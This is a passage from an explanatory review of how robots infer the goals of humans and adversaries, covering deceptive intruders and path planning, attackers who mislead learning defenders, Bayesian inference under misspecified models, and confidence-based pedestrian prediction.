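In Shen and How's simulated checkpoint, a harmless person walks on after a hand signal with probability 0.4 and otherwise stops. The table shows the typical result of ten hand signals for attackers who walk on more often, if the robot knows their probability of walking on. For example, an attacker who walks on with probability 0.9 typically does so nine times and stops once. Walking on multiplies the odds of hostility by 2.25 (0.9 ÷ 0.4) each time, and stopping multiplies them by one-sixth (0.1 ÷ 0.6). The ten responses together raise the odds by a factor of 246.

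| Attacker's probability of walking on | Steps gained | Odds of hostility multiplied by | Rise in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 (perfect imitation) | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.7 | 7 | 6.3 | 1.8 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 246 | 5.5 |
| 1.0 | 10 | about 9,500 | 9.2 |

The evidence grows much faster than the attacker's progress. An attacker who walks on half the time gives almost nothing away, but after ten signals it is only one step ahead of a harmless person. (Even a factor of 246 raises a prior of one in 10,000 to only about 2.4%.)

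A robot that misjudges how attackers behave can become confident that an attacker is harmless. Suppose it expects an attacker to walk on with probability 0.9 at each observation and a harmless person to do so with probability 0.4, but the real attacker walks on with probability 0.5. In ten observations, the attacker will on average walk on five times and stop five times. The five steps multiply the odds that the person is an attacker by 58, but the five stops divide them by nearly 7,800. If the robot started from even odds, it would then be more than 99% sure that the attacker is harmless.

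Stronger signals slow an imitator more. A harmless person walks on after a flare with probability 0.1, so a perfect imitator gains on average one step in ten flares, compared with four in ten hand signals. But when the person really is harmless, ten flares carry seven times the penalty of ten hand signals.

### Training a robot to expect deception

Shen and How trained their robot against computer-generated attackers, each a compromise between two policies. One is a Boltzmann-rational policy for getting close to the checkpoint, and the other is the policy of a harmless person. The attacker chooses the policy π that minimises

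D(π, goal-seeking policy) + w × D(π, harmless policy)

where w is the weight on deception. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The second D is the average rise in log-odds per signal, so it measures how quickly the attacker gives itself away.

If a purely goal-seeking attacker would keep walking after a hand signal with probability 0.9, a weight w of 1 lowers this to 0.71 and a weight of 2 lowers it to 0.61. In training, the program picked both w and the attacker's rationality coefficient at random between 1 and 2.

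The robot updates its belief using the average of these attacker models. Its reward after each round is

b ln b + (1 − b) ln(1 − b) − penalty for the signal

where b is the probability it gives to hostility. The first two terms add up to zero when the robot is certain and to −0.69 when b is 0.5. A round of complete uncertainty is therefore about as bad as setting off a flare at a harmless person, which has a penalty of 0.7.

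This formula rewards the robot for being certain, whether or not it is right. A robot with accurate likelihood models is usually right when it is certain, but one with poor models could earn nearly the full reward by becoming certain that an attacker is harmless.

The robot also gets a bonus for being unpredictable, so it chooses signals at random but favours the better ones, with probabilities proportional to exp(value ÷ 0.25). This is the Boltzmann-rational model again, but here it controls the robot's own behaviour.

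### Why the predictable robot lost

Shen and How compared this robot with a planner that allowed for errors in its model of the opponent but always gave the same signal for the same belief. They tested both against two kinds of attacker that neither had faced in training.

The first kind of attacker learned its own strategy and could see the robot's belief. The randomised robot did slightly better than the planner against it at every setting. The second kind followed a handwritten rule. After a hand signal or a loudspeaker warning, it stopped if the robot's belief that it was hostile was above a threshold, and otherwise kept walking. After a flare, it always kept walking. Against this second kind, the randomised robot ended with a much higher average belief in hostility than the planner did.

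The planner gave a hand signal when its suspicion was low and used the loudspeaker otherwise. It never set off a flare, the signal that harmless people seldom ignore. The attacker could therefore advance until suspicion rose, stop until it fell, and advance again.

Part of the randomised robot's advantage probably came from a flaw in the attacker's handwritten rule. An attacker that always walks on after a flare multiplies the odds that it is hostile by up to ten each time. A more careful attacker would sometimes stop. The learning attacker was free to do so, and against it the gap between the two robots was small.

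Randomisation also exposes harmless people to harsh signals. Even if the robot were certain that someone was harmless, its formula would still select a flare about 6% of the time. Over ten signals, nearly half of such people would face at least one flare. A real checkpoint would probably have to rule out the harsher signals when suspicion is low, which would make its signals somewhat more predictable to an attacker.

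The patrol tests of Ward and colleagues showed that acting at random does not help by itself either. The checkpoint robot chooses its signals at random but weights each one by how useful it is.

The study was a small simulation, with one person on a straight line who could only walk or stop. It also assumed a reasonably accurate model of harmless behaviour, which a real guard might not have. For the handwritten attacker, the researchers reported only how strongly the robots suspected it, so the results don't show whether the randomised robot would also suspect more innocent people.

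### Opponents that learn to deceive

Shen and How said that needing a ready-made opponent model was a limitation. In a follow-up, *Robust Opponent Modeling via Adversarial Ensemble Reinforcement Learning in Asymmetric Imperfect-Information Games*, Shen (2019) had the opponents learn by playing against the robot.

In the test game, an officer must decide whether a disguised traveller is a friend or an enemy before the traveller escapes into a river. Catching an enemy earns 10 points and catching a friend loses 20. An enemy can run straight home, or head for the friends' base at first and turn off at the river.

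An officer that practised against a single opponent learned to beat that opponent's tricks but handled others poorly. It scored −11.8 on average in training but −16.5 against a new opponent. An officer that practised against a changing group of opponents scored −13.2 in training and −14.4 against a new one.

The officer can also pay for a probe that identifies the traveller correctly 80% of the time. The traveller can't influence the reading by taking a detour. If the officer starts at even odds, one "enemy" reading raises the probability that the traveller is an enemy to 80%, which is above the roughly 67% needed to make catching the traveller worthwhile. A guard's nearest equivalent is to check a pass with the office that issued it, because the office's confirmation is harder to fake than a relaxed walk.

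### Disguising a destination

An intruder who can't hide its presence may still hide where it is going. Masters and Sardina (2017), in *Deceptive Path-Planning*, studied how long this can work against an observer who infers goals from the cost of plans, as in the method of Ramírez and Geffner. The intruder can hide the real goal by keeping several destinations about equally probable, or show a false one by making a decoy look more probable. (The simulated human who alternated between pedestrian-like and Segway-like movements in the tests of Hu and colleagues hid its type in much the same way.)

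Such a path has a last deceptive point, after which the true destination stays the most probable until the intruder arrives. For a defender, the useful result is a limit on how late that point can come. If all destinations are equally probable at the start, the true one must be the most probable once the intruder is closer to it than

(c + a − b) ÷ 2

Here a is the shortest distance from the start to the true target, b is the shortest distance from the start to the decoy, and c is the distance between the true target and the decoy.

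Suppose a fuel store and a radio mast are each 100 metres from the gate and 60 metres from each other. An intruder can then hide which one is the real target only until they are 30 metres from it, a distance they would cover in 20 seconds at 1.5 metres per second. A guard who needs a minute to respond would have to act before the target is clear. If the fuel store and mast were 20 metres apart, the guard could count on less than seven seconds. With several possible decoys, the one that gives the smallest distance sets the limit, so keeping valuable targets well apart gives guards more warning.

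Deception of this kind adds little distance. On 50 problems set on maps from computer games, the shortest paths averaged 215.9 in length. The shortest paths that concealed the destination up to the limit averaged 248.7, only 15% longer. Going to a decoy first made the journey 74% longer. Agents that aren't trying to deceive can be ambiguous too, since 40% of the shortest paths still didn't favour the true destination halfway to the limit.

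These results assume a naive observer that doesn't expect deception and judges only from the intruder's current position. Masters and Sardina note that if someone reached a decoy and kept going, a human would know at once that it wasn't the real goal, but the automated observer would still be fooled.

### Can people spot it?

In *Generation of Suspicious Behaviour*, Masters, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had thirty people watch animated agents in a warehouse, a hospital and a delivery network. The observers could mark each agent as suspicious, stop it or declare it safe. Some agents went straight to a dangerous goal, some went straight to a safe one, and others tried to conceal a dangerous goal.

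Participants marked deceptive agents as suspicious almost as often as agents that went directly to a dangerous goal (88% compared with 92%). But they took longer to do so, an average of 30 steps compared with 16. The deceptive routes were longer, which accounts for some of the delay. The deceptive agents also got closer to the dangerous goal before anyone marked them, to an average of 11.6 steps away compared with 14.7.

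Participants also marked 23% of the safe agents as suspicious and stopped 13% of them. They were less than four times as likely to mark a deceptive agent as a safe one, so a mark is weak evidence where attackers are rare. The participants knew that some agents were dangerous, and four-fifths of the clips showed one. A guard who sees thousands of ordinary visitors for each attacker would probably be less alert.

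### Repeated encounters

A deceptive route that works once may fail when repeated. In *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026) simulated 400 successive journeys past an observer that learned from each one. The observer saw roughly the first half of each path and guessed which of five goals the agent was heading for. It then received the full path and the agent's actual goal.

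Earlier deception methods fooled the observer at first, but became less effective as it learned their patterns. A new method that accounted for the observer's learning hid the agent's destination for longer, though its paths were slightly longer. When pursuers acted on the observer's guesses, capture rates rose over time for every method, but most slowly for the new one.

This is encouraging for defenders, but the observer had the unusual advantage of always learning the true goal afterwards. A guard may never find out where an intruder was going. The deceiver also had an advantage, because it received the observer's guesses after every journey. A defender can remove that advantage by keeping its predictions secret and not always visibly reacting to them.

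Most of this research also assumes that the observer can only watch. *Value of Information-based Deceptive Path Planning Under Adversarial Interventions* (2025) points out this gap and studies an observer that can interfere with the deceiver's route. *Receding Horizon Multi-Agent Deceptive Path Planner* (2026) extends deception to teams, but still assumes a passive observer who expects everyone to take the best path. In *Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition* (2025), the observer chooses actions that reduce its uncertainty about the goal, much as the hide-and-seek robot did. Results against passive observers therefore probably overstate how well deception would work against a guard who can close a door or ask a question.

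### Lying to a defender who learns

Some defenders expect many attacks and use the early ones to learn what the attacker wants. *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) showed that an attacker can benefit by behaving throughout as if it had different goals.

In their example, one guard can protect either of two targets, A and B, and the owner loses 1 from a successful attack on either. The attacker gains 3 from A or 1 from B, like the thief choosing between the server room and the storeroom. If the attacker behaves honestly, the owner learns these values and again has the guard protect A three-quarters of the time. The attacker then expects to gain 0.75 from either target, and the owner expects to lose 0.25 if the attacker breaks the tie by choosing A.

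If the attacker behaves as though A were also worth 1, the owner divides the guard's time equally. The attacker then attacks A, for an expected gain of 1.5, and the owner's expected loss doubles to 0.5. An attacker who really valued the targets equally might also attack A, so the attacks don't reveal the deception.

At the checkpoint, every pause set the attacker back a step, but here the attacker loses nothing by pretending once the owner has settled on a patrol. Gan and colleagues ignore any losses from pretending during the learning period because they assume this period is short compared with what follows.

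An equal split is also what the owner would choose with no information about the attacker, because it limits the expected loss to 0.5 whichever target the attacker prefers. Gan and colleagues proved that in such security games generally, the attacker can always get the best result available from lying by leading the defender to the strategy that limits its worst-case loss. Deception can therefore cancel the benefit of learning, but a defender who ends up with that strategy is no worse off than one who never tried to learn. Birmpas, Gan and colleagues (2020), in *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games*, showed that in a wider class of games, the follower can always find false preferences that mislead the leader almost as profitably as possible.

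### Making the lie unprofitable

The owner can respond by deciding in advance how to use what it learns. For example, it could protect A 50% of the time and B only 49% whenever the attacker seems to value the two targets equally. An attacker who really valued them equally would then attack B. The liar must also attack B to keep up the pretence, and its expected gain is 0.51, less than the 0.75 it would get by being honest.

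Gan and colleagues give an efficient way to compute the best policy of this kind for a finite list of attacker types. Under that policy, no type can gain by posing as another. However, they assume that the attacker never drops the pretence. An attacker planning one last raid could attack A, because what the owner learned from the raid would no longer matter.

Their other defence uses randomisation and doesn't need a list of types. The owner makes tiny random changes to the patrol, so an attacker who seems indifferent between targets will sometimes prefer one and sometimes another. An honest attacker loses nothing, but a liar can't count on getting the target it secretly wants. In the example, the liar would have to attack A and B equally often, for an expected gain of 1.0. That is less than the 1.5 it would gain by lying without randomisation, but more than the 0.75 it would gain by being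 honest, so it still has an incentive to lie.

In tests on randomly generated games, ignoring manipulation usually did the defender little harm. It did much more harm when the list of types always included an attacker whose gains exactly matched the defender's losses, because other attackers could then profit by posing as that type. The computed policy recovered much of the loss, and the randomised policy's results usually fell between those of the computed policy and those of ignoring manipulation.

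An attacker can pose only as a type on the defender's list. Leaving a type off the list prevents attackers from posing as it, but also leaves the defender unprepared for a real attacker of that type.

### Is it still worth learning?

A defender can gain from learning from a possible attacker's behaviour, even if the attacker is fully strategic and patient, when the defender commits in advance to a plan for the whole series of encounters. In *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?*, Albert, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) found that in random games, the probability that such a defender can gain from learning approaches one as the number of possible attacker types grows.

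That result concerns average performance and requires a known prior over the types. Albert and colleagues point out that learning generally doesn't help a leader who wants the best worst-case outcome, which fits the findings of Gan and colleagues. Randomly generated games may also make learning look more useful than it is in security, since they allow shared interests that a guard and an intruder may not have.

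Güçlü, Bose and Başar (2026), in *Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design*, calculated how the harm depends on how much the other agent can manipulate. Their leader sets incentives for a follower whose type it doesn't know. The follower has a limited budget, C, for departing from its best immediate response. Over T rounds, the leader's worst-case loss from not knowing the type grows in proportion to

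max(log T, min(C, T))

If the follower's manipulation budget is fixed, the leader's average loss per round shrinks towards zero as it learns. If the budget grows in proportion to the number of rounds, the leader keeps losing at a steady rate. The proof relies on the fact that when a leader can accurately distinguish two similar types of follower, one type has a reason to pose as the other. A little manipulation can even help the leader. In one example, the follower's attempt to mislead the leader partly corrected a bias in the leader's estimates. The model concerns incentives such as taxes and insurance contracts, so it is only a rough guide to security.

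A robot that learns only from the results of its own actions can be deceived in a different way. *Optimism as a Vulnerability* (2026) describes a leader that makes one of a learner's options rewarding until the learner favours it, then changes its own behaviour to take advantage. In some kinds of game, the leader gains more this way than it could against a perfectly rational opponent. A guard robot that chose patrol routes by their past results could have the same weakness. An intruder could stage harmless incidents at one end of a site to draw the robot there, then break in at the other.

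## What happens to the belief when every hypothesis is wrong?

A robot can become confident of something false without anyone trying to deceive it. Bayes' rule only compares the types on the robot's list with one another, so it can't show that all of them are wrong. When they are (misspecification), the belief usually settles on the type that fits the observations least badly, and more observations make the robot surer of it.

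Suppose a delivery robot keeps meeting a hospital porter at the same corridor junction. The porter has a 60% chance of turning left on each trip and otherwise turns right. The robot considers two types of porter. Type A turns left 90% of the time and type B 30% of the time. Each left turn divides the odds of B by three (0.9 ÷ 0.3), and each right turn multiplies them by seven (0.7 ÷ 0.1). In the table, the odds start even and exactly 60% of the observed turns are to the left.

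| Turns observed | Odds of B against A | Robot's forecast of a left turn |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 60% |
| 10 | 3.3 to 1 | 44% |
| 20 | 11 to 1 | 35% |
| 50 | about 390 to 1 | 30% |

Both types are wrong by 30 percentage points. The robot comes to favour B because right turns have only a 10% chance under A, and Bayes' rule sharply lowers the probability of a type when events that are rare under it occur. Before any observations, the robot's forecast of a left turn was exactly right, because the average of 90% and 30% is 60%. After 50 observations, it expects half as many left turns as the porter makes.

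### The least bad type

The type that wins is the one with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the real behaviour:

D(type) = Σ P(a) × ln[P(a) ÷ P(a | type)]

P(a) is the real probability of action a, and the sum runs over all actions. In the example, D is 0.31 nats for A and 0.19 nats for B (nats are the unit for natural logarithms). The log-odds of B therefore rise by about 0.12 nats per observation on average. After 50 observations, the typical odds are exp(50 × 0.119), or about 390 to 1.

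*Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (Berk, 1966) showed that, under certain conditions, the belief ends up inside a set of types that depends on the model, the prior and the real behaviour. *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) extended this kind of result to much more flexible models, where the belief also gathers around whichever allowed possibility diverges least from the real behaviour.

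Berk's set can contain more than one type, in which case the belief need not converge. If the porter turned left on about 64% of trips, the evidence would favor neither A nor B on average, and the odds would wander, so the robot would be nearly certain of A for a while and then nearly certain of B.

Luck also matters a lot over 50 observations. Replacing one right turn with a left turn divides the odds of B by 21. With 32 left turns instead of 30, the robot slightly favors A, and this porter makes 32 or more about a third of the time. In nine cases out of ten, the robot ends up at least 94% sure of one of the two wrong types. After 500 observations, it favors A only about 4% of the time.

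Jewson (2026) points out in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* that a bad prior matters less as data accumulate, but more data generally won't correct a wrong likelihood model. The width of the belief also no longer reliably indicates how wrong it might be.

One remedy in Jewson's review is to raise each likelihood to a power between 0 and 1, so that every observation counts for less. With a power of 0.1, the odds after 50 observations would be only 1.8 to 1, and the forecast would be 51%. But the belief would still move towards B, and after 500 observations the odds would again be about 390 to 1. Other remedies replace the likelihood with a different measure of fit, which can change which type the robot favours. For example, if the robot scored its types by squared error, A and B would tie.

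### When beliefs come right, and when it doesn't matter

*Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, 2015) analyses what a robot can rely on in each case. When the true type is on the robot's list and never changes, Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applies, so the robot's predictions eventually become correct, though it may never learn which type it is facing.

Albrecht and colleagues give an example in which a partner cooperates as long as the robot does. If the robot betrays it, the partner may start retaliating permanently, with probability 0.1 if it is the first type and 0.5 if it is the second. If it retaliates immediately, the odds shift by a factor of five towards the second type. They never change again, because both types now behave identically.

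A filter that assumes a fixed type can fail completely if the type keeps changing. If an agent is equally likely on each move to be "always left" or "always right", both types soon have a probability of zero. Adding the likelihoods over time, instead of multiplying them, avoids this, but the belief may then never converge to the true type. If an agent always turns left, and the list contains that type and one that turns left half the time, multiplying moves the belief in the true type towards one. Adding gives the true type one point per turn and the other type half a point, so the belief stays at two-thirds.

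Albrecht and colleagues proved that adding likelihoods leads to the correct belief if the types eventually stop behaving randomly and stop choosing the same actions as each other. Boltzmann-rational types with a fixed β never meet this condition, because they always give every action a nonzero probability.

A robot can still succeed at its task when every type on its list is wrong. Suppose an agent alternates left, right, left, right, and the robot has to match the agent's move once. The robot's list contains "always right" and "repeat left, right, right". Each type is wrong about half the time, but both correctly predict "right" on the second move, so the robot succeeds by that move. If the only type on the list is "right, left, right, left", the robot is wrong on every move and never succeeds, though it always expects to succeed on the next one. Albrecht and colleagues call a list "critical"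 if a robot using it can get stuck in a cycle like this.

For lists of hypotheses that can't trap the robot, they compared it with an ideal robot that knows everyone's type. If the ordinary robot only takes actions that really could lead to success, it has some chance of finishing the task whenever the ideal robot does. If the ideal robot always finishes, the ordinary one will too, as long as it only reaches situations the ideal robot might also reach. Under the stricter condition that both robots move between equivalent situations with the same probabilities, they have the same chance of finishing by any deadline.

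These conditions concern the robot's choices, so they can hold even when the types are quite inaccurate. An engineer can check the strictest one with existing software, but the check requires a model of the real agent, so it suits simulation better than meeting an unfamiliar agent. The guarantees are also about finishing a task, so to cover safety, the engineer would have to define a collision as a failure to finish.

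### Where the errors come from

A missing goal is the easiest error to understand. If a man is walking to a café that isn't on the robot's list, the robot treats each step as evidence for whichever listed goal lies in roughly the same direction, until he walks past it. A robot can also be wrong about what a person was able to do. A woman who walks along the kerb instead of crossing seems not to want to cross, unless the car knows that a railing is blocking her way. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) found that this kind of error can have a catastrophic effect on the inferred goals.

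A wrong β may do less harm than the pedestrian example suggests, depending on what the robot is inferring. In inverse reinforcement learning, the robot fits a reward function, which scores each action or outcome, to the person's behaviour instead of choosing from a list of goals. β and the reward appear in the Boltzmann-rational model only as a product, so assuming a β twice the true value halves the inferred rewards but keeps their order. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that the demonstrator's shortfall, as judged by the assumed model, grows with the square of the mismatch, so small errors in β have little effect.

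A robot choosing from a list of goals with fixed values can't rescale those values to compensate for a wrong β, so the error distorts its confidence. For example, a car was 83% sure that a man would cross when it should have been 40% sure. A single β may also be wrong for part of a task, since the same person can be precise in one situation and clumsy in another. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024) replaces the constant with a function that gives each state its own β.

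Random mistakes tend to cancel out over many observations, but systematic ones don't. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) describes a short-sighted agent that looks at most four steps ahead, so it goes to a small reward nearby because it can't see a large one further off. An observer using the Boltzmann-rational model concludes that the nearby reward must be worth nearly as much as the distant one. In the paper's simulations, such misreading did far more damage than the irrationality itself. An observer who knew which bias the agent had could sometimes infer its goals better than if the agent had behaved perfectly.

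People may also act sensibly on false beliefs. If a pedestrian steps out because she hasn't seen a car, a model that assumes she has seen it would treat her as confident that it will stop. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a computer game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad. The players didn't allow properly for gravity and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. An observer who assumed they were skilled pilots would tend to guess that the pad was nearer the middle than it was.

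Habits can also make the robot count the same evidence several times, as it did with the man avoiding a puddle. Suppose someone takes the same slightly inefficient route to work for four days, and each trip multiplies the odds favoring one wrong goal over the right one by e, or about 2.7. Under the Boltzmann-rational model, the four trips together multiply the odds by e⁴, or about 55. If the person chose the route only once and then repeated it out of habit, the factor should be about 2.7.

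The hardest case is probably a person who adapts to the robot. Suppose a car considers only two hypotheses, that the other driver always gives way or always holds firm, but the real driver gives way to cars that wait and holds firm against cars that push. When the car waits, the driver gives way, so the car pushes next time. The driver then holds firm, so the car goes back to waiting. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto, 2019) analyses learners whose actions affect what they observe, and notes that these actions sometimes never settle down.

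A person who is new to a task changes too. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) assumes only that the learner will eventually do about as well as the best fixed strategy. In general, an observer can then work out which action the learner prefers in each state, but not how strongly they prefer it to the others. A robot often needs to know the strength of a preference, for example to decide whether it is worth making someone wait. Under stronger assumptions, close to the Boltzmann-rational model, the observer can approximately recover the whole reward function. But the paper points out that a learner could follow that model exactly only if they already knew the value of every action.

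### A model for consistent mistakes

In *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, Laidlaw and Dragan (2022) tried to fix the Boltzmann-rational model's failure to learn habits. In their example, a person can walk to work by three routes and takes route A four days in a row, although route B is shorter. The model still predicts route B on the fifth day, because the person's destination is already given and nothing else in the model can explain a preference for A.

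Their alternative assumes that a person picks a whole policy and sticks to it:

P(policy) ∝ exp(β × expected total reward of the policy)

Good policies are still the most likely, but the robot now keeps a belief over policies and updates it with every action. After four days of route A, policies that include route A have gained most of the probability, so the robot predicts route A for the fifth day.

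The number of possible policies is very large, so Laidlaw and Dragan approximated the distribution with a neural network. The network takes the current state and a short list of random numbers, and each list produces a different policy. Training rewards policies for doing the task well and for differing from one another. It needs no recordings of people, but it needs the reward function, so the robot has to know what the person is trying to achieve.

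The new model was tested on recordings of real people playing Overcooked, a game in which two cooks make and deliver soup. In all three kitchens, the Boltzmann-rational model predicted players' next actions no better than random guessing. The new model did nearly as well as one trained to imitate a large set of human games, although it learned each person's habits from less than three minutes of play.

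Laidlaw and Dragan then trained robot cooks to work with each model and paired them with a simulated human. The cooks trained with the new model consistently did better than those trained with the Boltzmann-rational model. Surprisingly, cooks that could remember their partner's earlier actions did about as well as cooks that couldn't. The gain in teamwork therefore may not have come from adapting to the partner, although Laidlaw and Dragan suggest that cooks with memory may be harder to train.

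Laidlaw and Dragan argue that if the Boltzmann-rational model can't explain behaviour when the reward is known, it can't recover the right reward from behaviour either. This seems too strong, since a model with the wrong β predicts actions badly but can still rank rewards correctly. They did not use the new model to infer people's goals, and left that to later work. The result is still a serious warning about the likelihoods many intent-inference systems use, because the players had an obvious goal and were fairly good at the game.

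### How far do small errors spread?

Nobody will ever have a perfect model of human behaviour, so it matters whether small errors in the model cause only small errors in the inferred goals. Hong and colleagues proved one discouraging result and one encouraging one. The discouraging result is that when actions can vary continuously, as steering does, any set of observations is compatible with a possible human who behaves almost exactly as the model assumes but whose real reward is very far from the inferred one. The proof changes this person's behaviour only at the precise actions in the data, and such a coincidence is unlikely in practice.

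The encouraging result needs an extra assumption, strong log-concavity. Roughly, if raising the reward for chocolate has made someone prefer it to vanilla, raising it further must never make them switch back. Under that assumption,

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2 ÷ c) × average divergence between the real and assumed behaviour

where c measures how strongly the assumption holds. Halving the divergence then halves the bound on the error. In simulations with short-sighted agents, agents with false beliefs and agents that were still learning, smaller errors in the model did go with smaller errors in the reward. The same happened with a program trained to imitate the ten Lunar Lander players. However, the only unknown in that test was the position of the landing pad, and most human goals are more complicated.

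*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) is much more pessimistic. Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues measured error by the distance between the numbers in two reward functions, which can be tiny even when the functions rank all policies in opposite orders. They used a measure that is zero only when the rankings agree, and proved that under the Boltzmann-rational model, arbitrarily small changes in behaviour can produce almost the largest possible error. The model is robust to any error in β, but not to even a tiny error in the discount rate, which sets how much less a person values later rewards than immediate ones.

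Some very different reward functions produce identical behaviour, so a small error in the observer's model can make the inferred reward badly wrong. Suppose a reward function adds a bonus for entering a room and a matching penalty for leaving it. With the right discount rate, the two cancel exactly and don't affect behaviour. If the observer assumes a slightly different rate, a small fraction of the bonus is left over. The bonus can be arbitrarily large, so this remainder can outweigh the person's real reward. A mistaken model of how actions change the world causes the same kind of error.

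The two papers conflict less than they seem to, because Skalse and Abate consider the worst case over all reward functions, while Hong and colleagues consider average errors from fairly natural biases. A robot choosing between three cups is in a better position than either result suggests, because its short list of goals excludes rewards with enormous bonuses that cancel out. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible rewards could avoid some of their results, as long as the true reward is among those left. The short list therefore protects the robot from one kind of error but exposes it to another if the true goal is missing from the list.

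More recent work has mainly clarified what an observer has to assume. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) separates statistical error from the error of assuming the wrong decision model. It bounds the statistical error, but if the decision model is wrong, the inferred reward may not be the person's actual reward. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a condition under which the reward can be identified exactly. The observer must know of a way of behaving that earns zero reward on average in every state. Standing still would not qualify for a pedestrian who is late for a train, because waiting would have negative reward for her.

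### Strange goals or bad planning?

Since people are irrational, a robot might try to learn a person's goals and their irrationality together. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that a robot can never separate the two from behaviour alone. They describe a person as a reward function plus a "planner", which turns the reward into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner turns that reward into that behaviour.

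Suppose a woman walks briskly to a bus stop. She may want to catch a bus and be good at getting what she wants. She may want to avoid buses but always act against her own goals. Or she may want nothing and walk there automatically. All three explanations fit what she does, and watching her elsewhere won't rule any of them out, because each can be extended to cover whatever she does there.

Choosing the simplest explanation does not favour a realistic one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Reversing both adds almost nothing to the program, so the perverse bus-hater is about as simple as the ordinary passenger. Explanations such as "she wants to do exactly what she does" are even simpler, because they need only a description of her behaviour. A realistic account is longer because it also has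 to specify her biases in detail.

The last step is less secure than the others. Armstrong and Mindermann call it a conjecture and support it with examples, such as how judgements of what is rational vary between cultures. A program's length also depends on the programming language, so the argument needs a "reasonable" language, which nobody has defined precisely. But the problem of reversed goals doesn't depend on the conjecture.

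They answer that an observer has to bring in "normative assumptions" about goals or rationality, which no observation could supply. People evidently share some of these, because they often agree about what a stranger wants. The Boltzmann-rational model also contains one. Its probabilities stay the same if the signs of β and every Q are reversed, so an engineer who requires β to be positive is assuming that people tend to pursue what they want.

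The ambiguity is harmless to a car that only needs to forecast the woman's movements. It matters much more to a robot that is trying to help her, because the robot should hold the bus if she is a passenger and send it away if she is a bus-hater.

*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes watching people do tasks whose rewards are already known. If someone steers a robot arm towards a cup they have been told to pick up, any detour shows how they steer, not what they want. The robot can use that knowledge when the target is unknown. This works only if people make the same mistakes in both settings, and someone who steers carefully in a ten-minute calibration session may be much less careful at the end of a shift.

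## How can a robot notice that its model of the other agent is failing?

A robot can discover that every type on its list is wrong by comparing its forecasts with what the other agent then does. Bayes' rule alone doesn't include this check. If each of a pedestrian's last three steps was improbable under even the best type on the list, the robot has reason to doubt the whole list, however high a probability it assigns to that type.

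### Confidence in the model

A robot can notice that its model is failing by tracking a number already in it, the rationality coefficient β, which normally describes how strongly a person favours better actions. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, treated β as the robot's confidence in its own model. Suppose a woman walking to a door goes round some spilt coffee that the robot doesn't know about. Her detour is sensible, but it looks erratic to the robot, so the robot's estimate of β falls.

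The robot keeps a belief over about ten values of β, updates it with Bayes' rule after every observation, and averages its forecasts over those values. The forecast is a narrow path to the door when β is high and spreads over much of the floor when β is low. The planner rejects any point with a collision chance above 1%, so a wider forecast normally makes the robot keep further away.

Suppose the robot considers only two values of β, 3 and 0, and starts with even odds between them. At each step, the woman can go straight towards the door (value 0) or veer left or right (value −1). If β is 3, she goes straight with probability 0.91 and veers to each side with probability 0.05. If β is 0, each move has probability one-third. Before each step, the robot replaces 10% of its belief with even odds, so old observations gradually count for less.

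| What the robot has seen | Belief that β is 3 | Forecast: straight on | Forecast: left or right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.50 | 62% | 38% |
| Five steps straight on | 0.97 | 89% | 11% |
| Then one step to the left | 0.61 | 68% | 32% |
| Then a second step to the left | 0.17 | 43% | 57% |

A robot can keep a joint belief over β and her possible goals, as Yin and colleagues' program does with α. If she then walks to a place that isn't on the robot's list of goals, her path looks erratic for every goal on the list, and the robot's estimate of β falls for all of them.

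### The coffee spill

Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them in a simulation where a small drone crossed the same room. The drone either inferred β or used a fixed value of 10 (high confidence) or 0.05 (low confidence).

| What the person did | Closest distance to the person | Flight time |
|---|---|---|
| Walked straight to a known goal | Similar for all three | Similar for all three |
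| Went round a spill the drone didn't know about | Generally greatest with inferred β | Shortest with inferred β |
| Visited two known goals, then an unlisted one | Similar for all three | Several seconds shorter with inferred β |

Oddly, the always-doubtful drone came closer to people than the adaptive one when there was a spill. The cause may be the probability dilution that Serfling and colleagues warn about. The drone counted as colliding if it was inside a 0.3-metre square around the person, and the room was 3.66 metres across. If the forecast were spread evenly over the floor, the chance of a collision at any one spot would be only 0.7%, which is within the 1% limit. (The drone added a margin for errors in its own flight, which raises this figure.) A very low β could therefore lead a robot to pass closer to people.

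The people had never shared the room with the simulated drone, so we can't tell from the test how they would have reacted to it. The planner also measured each path's risk only at its riskiest moment, which underestimates the total risk. Fisac and colleagues relied on frequent replanning to make up for this.

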